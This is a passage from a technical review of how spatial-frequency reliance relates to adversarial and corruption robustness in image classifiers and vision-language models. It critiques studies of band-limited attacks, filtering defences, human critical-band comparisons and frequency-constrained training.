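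Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks work through middle and high frequencies in CNNs and through low and middle frequencies in ViTs. This agrees with the earlier tests of small kernels, in which ViTs had lower-frequency perturbations. However, the filtering method tends to hide low-frequency attacks on CNNs, because a narrow filter leaves little accuracy for an attack to reduce. With a filter eight frequencies wide, the ordinary ResNet-18 in the table above scored only 17.9% on clean images, so the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy could be at most 17.9 points, whatever the low-frequency perturbation did.

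Image size may also distort the comparison. One of the transformers was ViT-B/16, which would cut a CIFAR-10 image into only four patches, so the researchers probably enlarged the images first. If the new size was 224 pixels, all the original detail would lie in the lowest seventh of the frequency scale. Perturbations of that detail would then count as low-frequency for the ViT and high-frequency for the CNN.

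Swapping frequency bands is a fairer test because the image stays complete. Chen and colleagues combined the low frequencies of an adversarial image with the high frequencies of its clean version, and vice versa, for ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18s. As they added more of the adversarial spectrum, accuracy fell gradually from its clean level to its level under attack, so the attack's effect was spread over many frequencies. Repeating the test on ViTs at the same input size would show how much of the difference between the architectures is real.

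### CLIP and vision-language models

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, studied CLIP, which classifies pictures by comparing them with written descriptions. They divided the energy of the loss gradient into frequency bands for four versions of CLIP's image encoder, all ViTs. The middle and high frequencies held 89% to 95% of the energy, and they conclude that CLIP is biased towards these frequencies.

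The figures are also close to those of a flat spectrum. If the low band ends at 40 cycles, the radius of the filter the same researchers use in their defence, it contains 10.0% of the waves at an input width of 224 pixels and 4.5% at 336 pixels. The measured low-frequency shares were 9.8%, 11.0% and 10.7% for the three smaller inputs and 5.2% for the largest. With that boundary, CLIP would be about equally sensitive to the average wave in either band. Its perturbations would be high-frequency in comparison with photographs, as those of Yin and colleagues are.

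Nie and colleagues also confined attacks to one band. Low-frequency attacks needed a limit of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255, and they left visible wavy patterns. Part of this gap arises because there are fewer low-frequency waves to use. In a linear model equally sensitive to every wave, an $\ell_2$ attack confined to frequencies below 30 cycles would have to be about four times as large as one using all the others. The measured factor of eight suggests some extra sensitivity at higher frequencies, although CLIP isn't linear and these were $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

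The paper offers a proof that attacks must favour high frequencies because the gradient of the attack opposes the gradient of a low-frequency constraint. But the proof assumes that the perturbation is high-frequency, and its final inequality holds for any perturbation whose high-frequency part affects the output, however small that part is. The proof therefore doesn't explain why an attacker would choose those frequencies.

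Low-frequency attacks look much more effective in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures, on 400 multiple-choice questions with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack succeeded on 81% of the questions when it could use all frequencies, 79% when confined to low frequencies and 82% when confined to high ones.

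The two results are compatible if we account for the size of the attack. At 1/255 or 2/255, some bands are more effective than others, but at 8/255 an attack confined to any one band may be more than large enough to succeed. As in the comparison of small-kernel networks, the success rates are too high to use for ranking the bands.

Another reason for caution about the Qwen results is that random noise, at strengths from 1/255 to 16/255, changed about half of the model's answers in every frequency band. Shifting the picture changed only 6% of answers, and rotating it changed 12%. A difference in how the software processed clean and noisy pictures could explain why such faint noise was surprisingly disruptive, and could also have inflated the adversarial success rates. Running the noise test at zero strength would settle whether processing alone changes the answers.

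### Defences that filter or detect perturbations

A low-pass filter in front of a network removes most of the energy of a perturbation with a flat spectrum but little of a photograph's. For images 224 pixels wide, a filter with a sharp cutoff at 40 cycles per image removes 90% of such a perturbation's energy. It keeps about 92% of a photograph's energy, excluding average brightness, according to the power law fitted to ImageNet. This is why filters can do well in tests against attacks that were computed without the filter in place.

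The protection is weaker when the attack is stronger or lies at frequencies that the filter lets through. Nie and colleagues found that low-pass filtering raised CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 1.0% to 34.5% under an attack limited to 1/255. Under a stronger attack at 4/255, the filtered model scored only 8.2% on datasets with closely similar classes, such as breeds of pet. Among the competition models that Sharma and colleagues studied, the winning defence, a trained denoiser, added no protection against low-frequency perturbations.

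An attacker who knows about the filter can also calculate gradients through it and look for a perturbation that the filter doesn't remove. Such an attack will probably succeed, since attacks on the networks trained on low-pass images succeeded within the frequency band that remained. A fair test of a filter must therefore attack the filter and the network together.

Detection of adversarial images uses the same difference between photographs and perturbations. Nie and colleagues compare CLIP's internal representations of an image and a blurred copy. The two stay similar for clean images and for images with random noise, but diverge for adversarial ones. Against ten steps of PGD at 1/255, the area under the detection curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was above 0.95 on all 15 datasets. Random noise of comparable size passes as clean, which shows that the detector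 responds to the perturbation's effect on CLIP and not only to extra high-frequency energy.

When the detector flags an image, the defence adjusts the image so that CLIP's description of it moves away from the original description and towards that of the blurred copy. This raised average accuracy under attack to 58.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.7 points. Some of the scores are suspiciously good. On pictures of aircraft, accuracy was higher under attack (31.2%) than without it (22.7%). The attack used the correct label to compute the perturbation, so undoing the perturbation can reveal that label. This suggests that the attacks were aimed at CLIP alone, and an attack aimed at the whole defence would probably lower the scores.

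An attack that altered colours over the whole picture exposed a different weakness, because blurring hardly affects such a change. The defended model scored 3.7%, barely more than the 2.2% of undefended CLIP.

A test that detects every adversarial attack may be picking up only how the attack was made. Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, limited the change to each cosine coefficient instead of each pixel, and a simple test of the coefficients detected every attack. The coefficients of clean images cluster around zero, but the attack pushed many of them to its upper or lower limit, which produced two peaks. The test picked up this effect of the size limit, and an attack with a different limit wouldn't produce the same pattern. The perturbations were also large, changing pixels by up to 0.122 (about 31/255) at the smaller of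 the two limits tested.

Attackers don't have to choose between high and low frequencies. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) built perturbations from overlapping Gabor patterns, which transferred between networks better than attacks that select frequencies in advance. The two kinds of attack have different size limits, however, so the comparison depends on how the researchers matched them. A detector that uses only the Fourier magnitudes of the whole image ignores position, so it may not distinguish a small Gabor patch from ordinary texture elsewhere in the image.

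## Comparisons across many models and with human observers

The evidence so far that robust networks rely on lower frequencies comes from studies of a few networks each. If frequency reliance causes vulnerability, it should also predict which of many networks are easiest to fool. Two large studies tested this. One compared 76 networks with 14 people and found strong correlations. The other compared 48 networks that differ only in their training and found that most such correlations hold only for some kinds of network or robustness.

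### Critical-band masking

Critical-band masking identifies the frequencies an observer needs by covering one band at a time with noise. Harvey Fletcher developed it to study hearing, and Solomon and Pelli used it in 1994 to study how people read letters. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied it to photographs:

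1. They turned 1,100 ImageNet pictures grey and cut the contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white.
2. They added Gaussian noise confined to one octave. There were seven octaves, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles, and four noise strengths (standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16). With the noise-free condition, this made 29 conditions of just over 30 pictures each.
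3. The observer sorted each picture into one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck.
4. For each octave, they found the weakest noise that brought accuracy down to 50%. An octave scored 4 if the weakest noise was enough, 1 if it took the strongest, and 0 if even the strongest was not enough.
5. They fitted a bell curve to the seven scores:

$$f(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the octave number, from 0 to 6. The fitted curve is the observer's channel. Its centre is $1.75\times2^{\mu}$ cycles, its bandwidth (the width at half height) is $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln4}$ octaves, and its peak noise sensitivity is $2^{A-4}$.

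For the averaged human data, the fit gave $A=4.00$, $\mu=4.50$ and $\sigma=0.42$. The human channel is therefore centred on 39.6 cycles and is 1.00 octave wide, running from 28 to 56 cycles. Earlier studies found a similar width for letters and striped patterns.

The estimate of exactly one octave is uncertain because only two non-zero scores seem to have determined the shape of the fitted curve. The curve has a height of about 2 at the octaves centred on 28 and 56 cycles and almost 0 at the other five. A lower curve with a bandwidth of 1.3 octaves would pass through the same two points and miss the zeros by less than 0.1. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the average bandwidth was 1.43 octaves. The human channel is narrow by any of these estimates, since noise in the other five octaves did not reduce people's accuracy to 50%.

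The networks included CNNs, ViTs and adversarially trained models. Subramanian and colleagues report bandwidths from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves and summarise them as two to four times the human width. An ordinary ResNet-50 has almost the same centre as people, 39.3 cycles, but a bandwidth of 4.0 octaves, so noise at 10 cycles also harms its performance. The parameters in the appendix imply wider channels for some networks, up to 8.9 octaves. The test covered only seven octaves, so a width of 8.9 shows little more than that noise harmed performance in nearly every band.

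Part of the difference may come from the eye rather than from recognition, because the eye's blur may have hidden some of the finest noise from participants. They took part online, on their own screens and with unlimited time.

### Correlations with shape bias and robustness

Subramanian and colleagues then compared the channels with shape bias, the tendency to classify objects by outline and not by surface pattern. Researchers measure it with the shape-against-texture pictures mentioned earlier, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The usual score, as given in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, is

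$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two numbers count the answers that match each cue. People score about 0.96, and ordinary ImageNet CNNs about 0.2.

Networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias between networks, and adding centre and peak noise sensitivity raised this to 51%. However, the most shape-biased networks were ViTs and large CNNs trained on far more data, which differ from the others in many ways besides their channels.

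The researchers measured adversarial robustness using 32 steps of PGD with a limit of 0.1 per pixel, about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Across all the networks, only peak noise sensitivity correlated significantly with accuracy under this attack. Among the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the three channel properties together explained 66% of the variance. That group had at most ten networks, and three unrelated quantities would on average explain a third of the variance among ten networks by chance.

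This relationship fits poorly with the idea that human-like channels make networks robust. The ResNet-50s trained more strongly against attacks were more robust but had wider channels, further from the human one. These networks differ only in the strength of their adversarial training, so the training must have caused the widening. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrower channels might make networks more robust, because people have narrow channels and, among the networks without adversarial training, the more robust ones also tended to have narrower channels.

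The result for adversarially trained networks also depended on the attack. When the attack used 20 steps and a more common limit of 4/255, the correlation with bandwidth disappeared. The researchers' explanation is that even light adversarial training was enough to resist this weaker attack, but results from the second study make this doubtful.

### Forty-eight networks with one architecture

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) restricted the comparison to 48 ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet. Fifteen came from a series of adversarially trained networks, including one with a perturbation limit of zero. The others were trained with different augmentations, improved training recipes, contrastive learning, or images with altered textures.

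The study measured low-frequency reliance as accuracy on low-pass images divided by accuracy on complete images, averaged over filters that keep the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the frequency range. High-frequency reliance is the same ratio for images that lack those frequencies. The study also measured shape bias and a revised version of the critical band.

The outcomes were accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and new ones like them, on corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, on drawings and other renditions, and under PGD. The table gives rank correlations across all 48 networks, from the poster by Gavrikov and Keuper. A value of 1 means that two measures put the networks in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and a dash means that the correlation was not statistically significant:

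| Measure | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted or difficult | Drawings and renditions | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency reliance | – | – | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| High-frequency reliance | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Shape bias | −0.76 | −0.53 | – | 0.47 |
| Channel bandwidth | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.31 | 0.49 |
| Channel centre | – | – | – | – |

No measure predicts every kind of generalisation. Low-frequency reliance is the best predictor of adversarial robustness but barely predicts the other kinds. Models with a stronger, more human-like shape bias tend to be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

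The link between high-frequency reliance and generalisation surprised the researchers, because people can hardly see anything in the high-pass images. But most networks kept only 1% to 3% of their accuracy on these images, and the highest score was 13%. Accuracy on the other benchmarks rose as networks began to recognise a few high-pass images, then levelled off or fell.

Gavrikov and Keuper consider frequency shortcuts as an explanation but doubt that so many different datasets share the same ones. Another possibility is that training on heavily altered images helps a network with unusual images in general, including high-pass ones. The network with the highest accuracy under standard corruptions was trained with a combination of two augmentation methods, and it also had one of the highest high-frequency scores (9%).

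### How a correlation can reverse within groups

The correlations with adversarial robustness change when adversarially trained networks are separated from the rest:

| Measure | All 48 | Adversarially trained (15) | Others (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency reliance | 0.73 | – | 0.53 |
| High-frequency reliance | −0.40 | −0.59 | 0.53 |
| Shape bias | 0.47 | – | – |
| Channel bandwidth | 0.49 | 0.65 | – |

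High-frequency reliance goes with lower robustness overall but with higher robustness among the 33 other networks. Six invented networks show how this can happen:

| Network | Training | High-frequency reliance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 4% | 10% |
| B | Ordinary | 6% | 15% |
| C | Ordinary | 8% | 20% |
| D | Adversarial | 0% | 50% |
| E | Adversarial | 1% | 55% |
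| F | Adversarial | 2% | 60% |

Within each group, the rank correlation between high-frequency reliance and robustness is exactly 1. Across all six networks it is −0.54, because adversarial training both lowers high-frequency reliance and raises robustness. Someone who saw only the combined figure might try to make networks robust by removing their high-frequency reliance, even though networks that rely more on high frequencies are more robust within each group.

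In the real data, only the 33 networks without adversarial training show the reversal. The adversarially trained networks all kept 1% or less of their accuracy on high-pass images, so their correlation of −0.59 depends on tiny differences in accuracy.

A dash can also hide a strong relationship, as four of the adversarially trained networks show. Their training limits are $\ell_2$ norms, and the last column is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on clean images:

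| Training limit | Low-frequency reliance | Channel bandwidth (octaves) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 5.67 | 75.8% | 18.9% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 6.45 | 74.8% | 53.8% | 72% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 7.86 | 70.4% | 64.4% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 7.92 | 56.1% | 53.6% | 96% |

As low-frequency reliance increases, accuracy under attack rises and then falls, a pattern that a rank correlation can't capture. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that too much low-frequency reliance is undesirable. But the fall comes from the loss of clean accuracy, while the share of correct answers that survive the attack keeps rising. This doesn't show that low-frequency reliance causes the increase, because both rise with the strength of the training.

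The attack was also very weak, with a limit of 0.5/255. Its step size was four times that limit, so each step sent pixels straight to the limit, and smaller steps might have found better perturbations. Even so, the most lightly trained network (limit 0.01) kept only 30.6% accuracy. That network is therefore unlikely to have withstood the 4/255 attack in the first study, although Subramanian and colleagues' explanation requires that it did.

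### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies find that adversarial training widens the channel and that, among adversarially trained networks, a wider channel goes with more robustness. They disagree about shape bias. In the first study, narrow channels went with a strong shape bias, but in the second, the correlation between bandwidth and shape bias is +0.62. The first result is due in large part to ViTs and CNNs trained on extra data, which the second study excludes. In the second study, adversarial training raises both bandwidth and shape bias, which probably accounts for much of the positive correlation.

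A more recent comparison also shows the effect of mixing architectures and datasets. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, evaluated 326 models and found that shape bias goes with higher accuracy on ImageNet, the opposite of the result for ResNet-50s alone. Shape bias also went with adversarial robustness overall, but not in every matched comparison:

| Matched comparison | Shape bias | Share of accuracy kept under attack |
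|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → adversarial training | 0.29 → 0.72 | 0.12 → 0.52 |
| Ordinary → vision-language model | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.18 → 0.10 |

In the second row, shape bias rises while robustness falls, so a stronger shape bias isn't enough to make a model robust.

Differences in image preparation can also distort such comparisons. Hesse and colleagues report that models trained with a modern recipe called A1 kept only 6% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images. Gavrikov and Keuper measured 50.9% accuracy on the same benchmark for a ResNet-50 trained with that recipe. The 6% figure is an average over several architectures, but a gap this large suggests that the two groups prepared the images differently. Gavrikov and Keuper cite inconsistent preparation as one reason to run every test on the same system.

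The critical-band test uses a fixed 50% accuracy threshold, which can make channels look wider in networks that are less accurate to begin with. Suppose noise in one octave removes half of a network's correct answers and noise in the neighbouring octaves removes a fifth. A network with 90% accuracy without noise falls to 45% in the first octave and 72% in the others, so only one octave counts as critical. A network that starts at 60% falls to 30% and 48%, so all of them count, although the noise had the same relative effect. Adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast pictures, so their channels look too wide.

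Gavrikov and Keuper therefore divided each accuracy by the network's accuracy without noise. They also tested all 1,000 classes, with all 50,000 validation images in every condition. The channels in the table above come from this version, so the fixed threshold can't be the only reason that adversarial training appears to widen them. Without normalisation, the 1,000-class test gave more than half of the networks a nonsensical bandwidth of 11,295 octaves, because every band counted as critical.

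Even the improved measure is coarse. At least 12 of the 48 networks have exactly the same centre, bandwidth and peak, since the fit uses only a few noise strengths. Results from the 16-class and 1,000-class versions of the test were also uncorrelated, so a weak correlation with robustness may be due as much to the test as to the networks.

There is less evidence for ViTs. Gavrikov and Keuper repeated their analysis on ViT-B/16 networks trained only on ImageNet and describe the results as in line with those for ResNet-50. They list five training methods, none of which is adversarial training, so the analysis can't show whether the split between the two groups also occurs in ViTs. *An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training* (2023) includes adversarially trained transformers and describes them as more human-like than robust CNNs.

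### Shape bias and low frequencies

Shape bias and low-frequency reliance are related but distinct. Blurring removes surface texture but leaves outlines recognisable, so the two would be expected to rise together, and across the 48 ResNet-50s they have a correlation of 0.66. There are clear exceptions, however. A network trained only on pictures with altered textures had a higher shape bias than the ordinary network (0.81 versus 0.21) but a lower low-frequency score (0.56 versus 0.63).

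Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, changed the frequencies directly. They blurred the test pictures and left the networks as they were. For a large CLIP-type model, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels had these effects:

| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered pictures |
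|---|---|---|---|
| Model, sharp pictures | 0.60 | 0.28 | 78% |
| Model, blurred pictures | 0.96 | 0.37 | 72% |
| People (average) | 0.96 | 0.43 | 72% |

Error consistency measures how often two observers fail on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Blurring raised error consistency for most of the models tested. The researchers also used gradient descent to find the filter that best matched human errors, and that filter was low-pass too.

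This is good evidence that the frequencies in the picture affect shape bias, but it doesn't show that the network itself has become more biased toward shape. Blurring removes much of the texture the network could otherwise use. The shape-bias score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model can score highly by getting a few shapes right and everything else wrong.

Wolff and colleagues attribute the effect to the human eye and early visual system, which act much like a low-pass filter when people see a picture for only 200 milliseconds, as in this benchmark. Their result is hard to reconcile with the one-octave channel. On a picture 224 pixels wide, their best blur halves the amplitude at about 17 cycles and leaves only 2% of it at 40 cycles, the centre of the human channel. The model therefore agreed best with people when the blur had removed most of the band that people supposedly need. Viewing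 time may explain this, because people in the masking study could look for as long as they liked. The methods also differ, since the masking study added noise and Wolff and colleagues removed detail.

Shape bias and frequency reliance also respond differently to instructions. Rewording the question changed InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias by 23.3 percentage points but barely changed its low-frequency preference in the tests by Gavrikov and colleagues.

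The shape-bias test is disputed, partly because its pictures separate shape and texture imperfectly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) also notes that people chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that the test measures which cue a network follows when the two conflict, not how much it needs each cue for ordinary pictures. The 51% of variance in the first study therefore concerns behaviour on unusual images.

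### Networks guided by brain recordings

The strongest correlation between frequency reliance and robustness comes from a smaller study. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, examined CNNs that had learned to classify ImageNet while matching recordings from one of seven regions of the human visual system. Networks guided by later regions were more robust. As a measure of frequency reliance, the researchers took the share of each network's perturbation spectrum that lay in each band, and correlated its change from an unguided network with the gain in robustness:

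| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The signs alternate, so robustness doesn't simply increase as reliance moves towards lower frequencies. The four figures are not independent, because the shares add up to 100%. The result for 7–14 cycles is also weak ($p=0.033$) for a study that tested several bands.

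When Shao and colleagues trained networks to rely more on the human channel, robustness fell, which suggests that the correlation of 0.98 is not causal.

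## Training experiments that force models to use chosen frequencies

Comparing trained networks can't show whether relying on certain frequencies makes them vulnerable, because the training that produced this reliance also has other effects. If the reliance itself causes vulnerability, training a network to rely on safer frequencies should make it harder to fool. Researchers have tried this using brain recordings, blurred or scrambled training images, and extra terms in the loss.

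### Networks that imitate the visual cortex of mice and monkeys

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) make the best case for low frequencies in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. They studied two CNNs trained to classify grey images while imitating V1, the first area of the cortex to process what an animal sees. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had to represent two images as similar whenever mouse V1 responded to them similarly, and a VGG-19 trained on TinyImageNet had to predict the responses of monkey V1.

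For each test image, the researchers ran several attacks and kept the smallest perturbation that produced a wrong class chosen in advance. They also made hybrid images and looked for the cutoff at which a network followed the low-frequency picture as often as the high-frequency one. A lower cutoff means more reliance on low frequencies. The table converts their frequencies to cycles per image:

| Network | Average smallest perturbation | Half of the perturbation's energy lies below | Hybrid-image cutoff |
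|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.34/255 | 14.1 cycles | 8.4 cycles |
| ResNet-18, mouse V1 | 3.09/255 | 10.1 cycles | 5.9 cycles |
| VGG-19, ordinary | 1.93/255 | 20.2 cycles | 13.6 cycles |
| VGG-19, monkey V1 | 2.64/255 | 19.6 cycles | 12.0 cycles |

Imitating mouse V1 more than doubled the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, and both frequency measures fell by more than a quarter. The monkey results fit the hypothesis less well, because the required perturbation grew by 37% but its spectrum hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency. They calculate that V1 neurons prefer about 2.7 cycles per image in mice and 16.3 in monkeys, after adjusting for how large the images appeared to each animal.

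Brain recordings could change many things about a network besides the frequencies it uses, so Li and colleagues also changed frequency directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on colour CIFAR-10 images with a fixed blur in front of the network. The blur has a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which halves the amplitude of a wave with 4 cycles across the image and leaves 6% of the amplitude at 8 cycles. The network kept about 90% accuracy, and they describe its robustness as similar to that of networks trained with established methods, even though the attacker could compute gradients through the blur. Too much blur lowered accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNet, other robust networks deviated more from the pattern of the blurred networks, so frequency seems to explain less of their robustness.

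A fixed blur weakens every incoming perturbation, both in training and at test time. The next experiments instead try to teach a network to prefer the low frequencies of a complete image.

### A visual diet modelled on human development

Babies see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world, and their vision takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this development by degrading the training images heavily at first, then gradually less. They tested the networks on ordinary sharp images, so any gain had to come from what the networks had learned.

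To imitate poor contrast vision, they take the Fourier transform of each image and delete every wave whose power is below

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest component, $t$ is the simulated age in months, $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are fixed settings. Since photographs have little power at high frequencies, this step also acts as a low-pass filter. If $\beta=10^{-4}$ and average brightness counts as the strongest component, the power law roughly implies that a "newborn" network loses typical waves above about 10 cycles.

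The main tests used ResNet-50 and ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday classes. Shape bias rose from 0.34 with ordinary training to 0.41 with the blur schedule alone, 0.73 with the contrast schedule alone and 0.85 with blur, contrast and colour together. The contrast schedule also gave more protection against attacks than either of the others. Lu and colleagues conclude that contrast matters more than blur, but their contrast step also removes high frequencies, so the result doesn't rule out frequency as the cause. They trained only one network for each of these conditions.

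A control experiment presented the same levels of degradation in random order. This produced less shape bias than the developmental order, so the gain isn't simply due to more varied training images. However, shape bias is a poor substitute for testing models under attack, since Wolff and colleagues could raise it just by blurring the test images.

Under the strongest PGD attack, the developmental schedule raised accuracy from 11% to 39%, but that attack could change each pixel by at most 0.001, or about 0.26/255. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so saving the attacked image would round the change away. The paper's "black-box attacks" are random noise, so they measure corruption robustness. Adversarially trained networks resisted the gradient attacks well but handled random noise worse, and they took 4.6 times as long to train.

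Experiments with blur alone suggest that it matters when networks see blurred images during training. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* reports that networks trained first on blurred and then on sharper images recognised strongly blurred pictures no better than networks that had never seen any. Networks that saw both kinds throughout training did much better, beating people by about 10%. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* likewise found that mixing blurred and sharp images widened the range of frequencies from which a network could recognise objects. Mixed training may therefore help a network use low frequencies without reducing its use of high ones. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) found that models that learn without labels became more robust to corruption when videos had infant-like limits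 on colour, sharpness and the pace of change.

### Frequency constraints in the loss

A more direct approach is to penalise the network for being sensitive to the wrong frequencies. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, take the Fourier transform of the loss gradient at each training image. Along each row and column of this spectrum, they calculate

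$$\mathcal B=\prod_i M_i^{\alpha_i}$$

where $M_i$ is the magnitude at the $i$-th frequency and the exponents $\alpha_i$ fall evenly from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest. Magnitudes of 4, 2 and 1 give $4^1\times2^0\times1^{-1}=4$, and the reverse order gives ¼. Doubling all three changes nothing, so the term rewards a shift towards low frequencies without rewarding smaller gradients overall. Reversing its sign in the loss pushes the network towards high frequencies.

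The researchers could therefore move the same kind of network in both directions. These are accuracies on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, for networks with single-step adversarial training:

| Extra term in the loss | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Towards high frequencies | 67.2% | 50.9% |
| None | 63.0% | 44.1% |
| Towards low frequencies | 56.6% | 42.0% |

Results varied by up to about four points between runs, but their order matches what we would expect from earlier work on filters, since fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency. Adding the low-frequency term to ordinary training left clean accuracy at 93.1% and improved accuracy under 14 of 19 corruptions. Chan and colleagues also report better adversarial robustness in some settings. These results are good evidence that the frequencies a network relies on affect its robustness to corruptions.

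For adversarial robustness, the effect depends on the dataset. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, required networks to give similar outputs for an image and its filtered copies:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1\|f(x)-f(x^{\text{low}})\|_2^2+\lambda_2\|f(x)-f(x^{\text{high}})\|_2^2$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $f$ gives the network's class scores before they become probabilities, and $x^{\text{low}}$ and $x^{\text{high}}$ are low-pass and high-pass copies of $x$. Setting $\lambda_2$ to zero constrains only the low frequencies. The researchers tried several cutoffs. The table gives the best accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.03 per pixel:

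| Constraint | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet (ten broad classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies only | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Low and high frequencies | 30% | 12% | 36% |

Bernhard and colleagues explain this by which frequencies carry the useful information in each dataset. House numbers are legible at low frequencies, while the classes in the other two datasets depend on a wider range. They conclude that forcing a network to rely on low frequencies isn't necessary for robustness. However, they used a different architecture for each dataset, which could explain part of the difference. The constraint on both ranges also requires the network to recognise low-pass images, so it doesn't show that a network can work without low frequencies.

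Their tests with adversarial training support the conclusion better. On CIFAR-10, adding a constraint on high frequencies alone raised accuracy under attack from 55% to 60% and left clean accuracy at 84%. Adversarial training already moves CIFAR-10 networks towards low frequencies, so the benefit may have come from restoring some balance between low and high frequencies. Either way, a network can become more robust without being pushed further towards low frequencies.

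All these constraints change the model in ways besides selecting a frequency band. For example, training a model to give matching outputs for an image and its filtered copy flattens the function between those two points, and a flatter function may be harder to attack whatever frequencies it uses.

### Guidance from seven regions of the human brain

The most thorough causal test starts from the brain-guided networks in the previous section. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, guided ResNet-18 networks with brain scans of a person looking at photographs. Because the scans covered only about 10,000 pictures, the researchers first trained a separate CNN to predict a region's response to any picture. They then froze this predictor $g$ and trained the classifier to minimise

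$$L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\|n(x)-g(x)\|_2^2$$

where $n(x)$ is the output of an extra head on the classifier and $\alpha$ is the weight of the guidance.

The seven regions lie along the ventral visual stream, the pathway the brain uses to recognise objects, from V1 at the start to the temporal-occipital region (TO) near the end. Control networks had no guidance, guidance from an untrained predictor, or guidance computed from the wrong pictures, and none was as robust as the guided networks. The benefit therefore depends on the information in the responses, not just on having a second task. The advantage of later regions is less certain, because TO also had the cleanest recordings and the most accurate predictor.

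Robustness correlates with the perturbation spectrum at 0.98 for the human channel, 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for the highest octave, but these correlations come from only ten networks, three of them controls. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) describes a similar profile in other brain-inspired networks, which use a mix of low and middle frequencies, while adversarially trained networks rely on low frequencies.

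### Phase scrambling

To find out whether a shift towards the human channel or the lowest frequencies causes the robustness, Shao and colleagues (2026) imposed such shifts on networks that had no brain guidance. They used phase scrambling, which keeps every wave at full strength but moves its crests to random places, except in the band that the network is supposed to use. The new phase of each wave is

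$$\phi'=\angle\big(M\,e^{j\phi}+(1-M)\,e^{j\phi_r}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the original phase, $\phi_r$ a random one, $\angle$ the angle of a complex number and $M$ a mask with values between 0 and 1. The phase is intact where $M=1$ and random where $M=0$.

In the four-pixel row 1, 0, 0, 0 from the first section, the two-cycle wave can only keep its sign or reverse it. Reversing it while keeping the other waves unchanged gives 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5. The energy is the same, but the white pixel no longer stands out. Filtering out the wave instead only blurs the pixel.

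Removing a band from the training images does not train a network to ignore that band when it appears in other images. Scrambling does, because it leaves the band in place but makes it much less informative about the label. When the researchers repeated the experiment with filters, the networks' reliance on frequencies shifted less precisely and no network became more robust.

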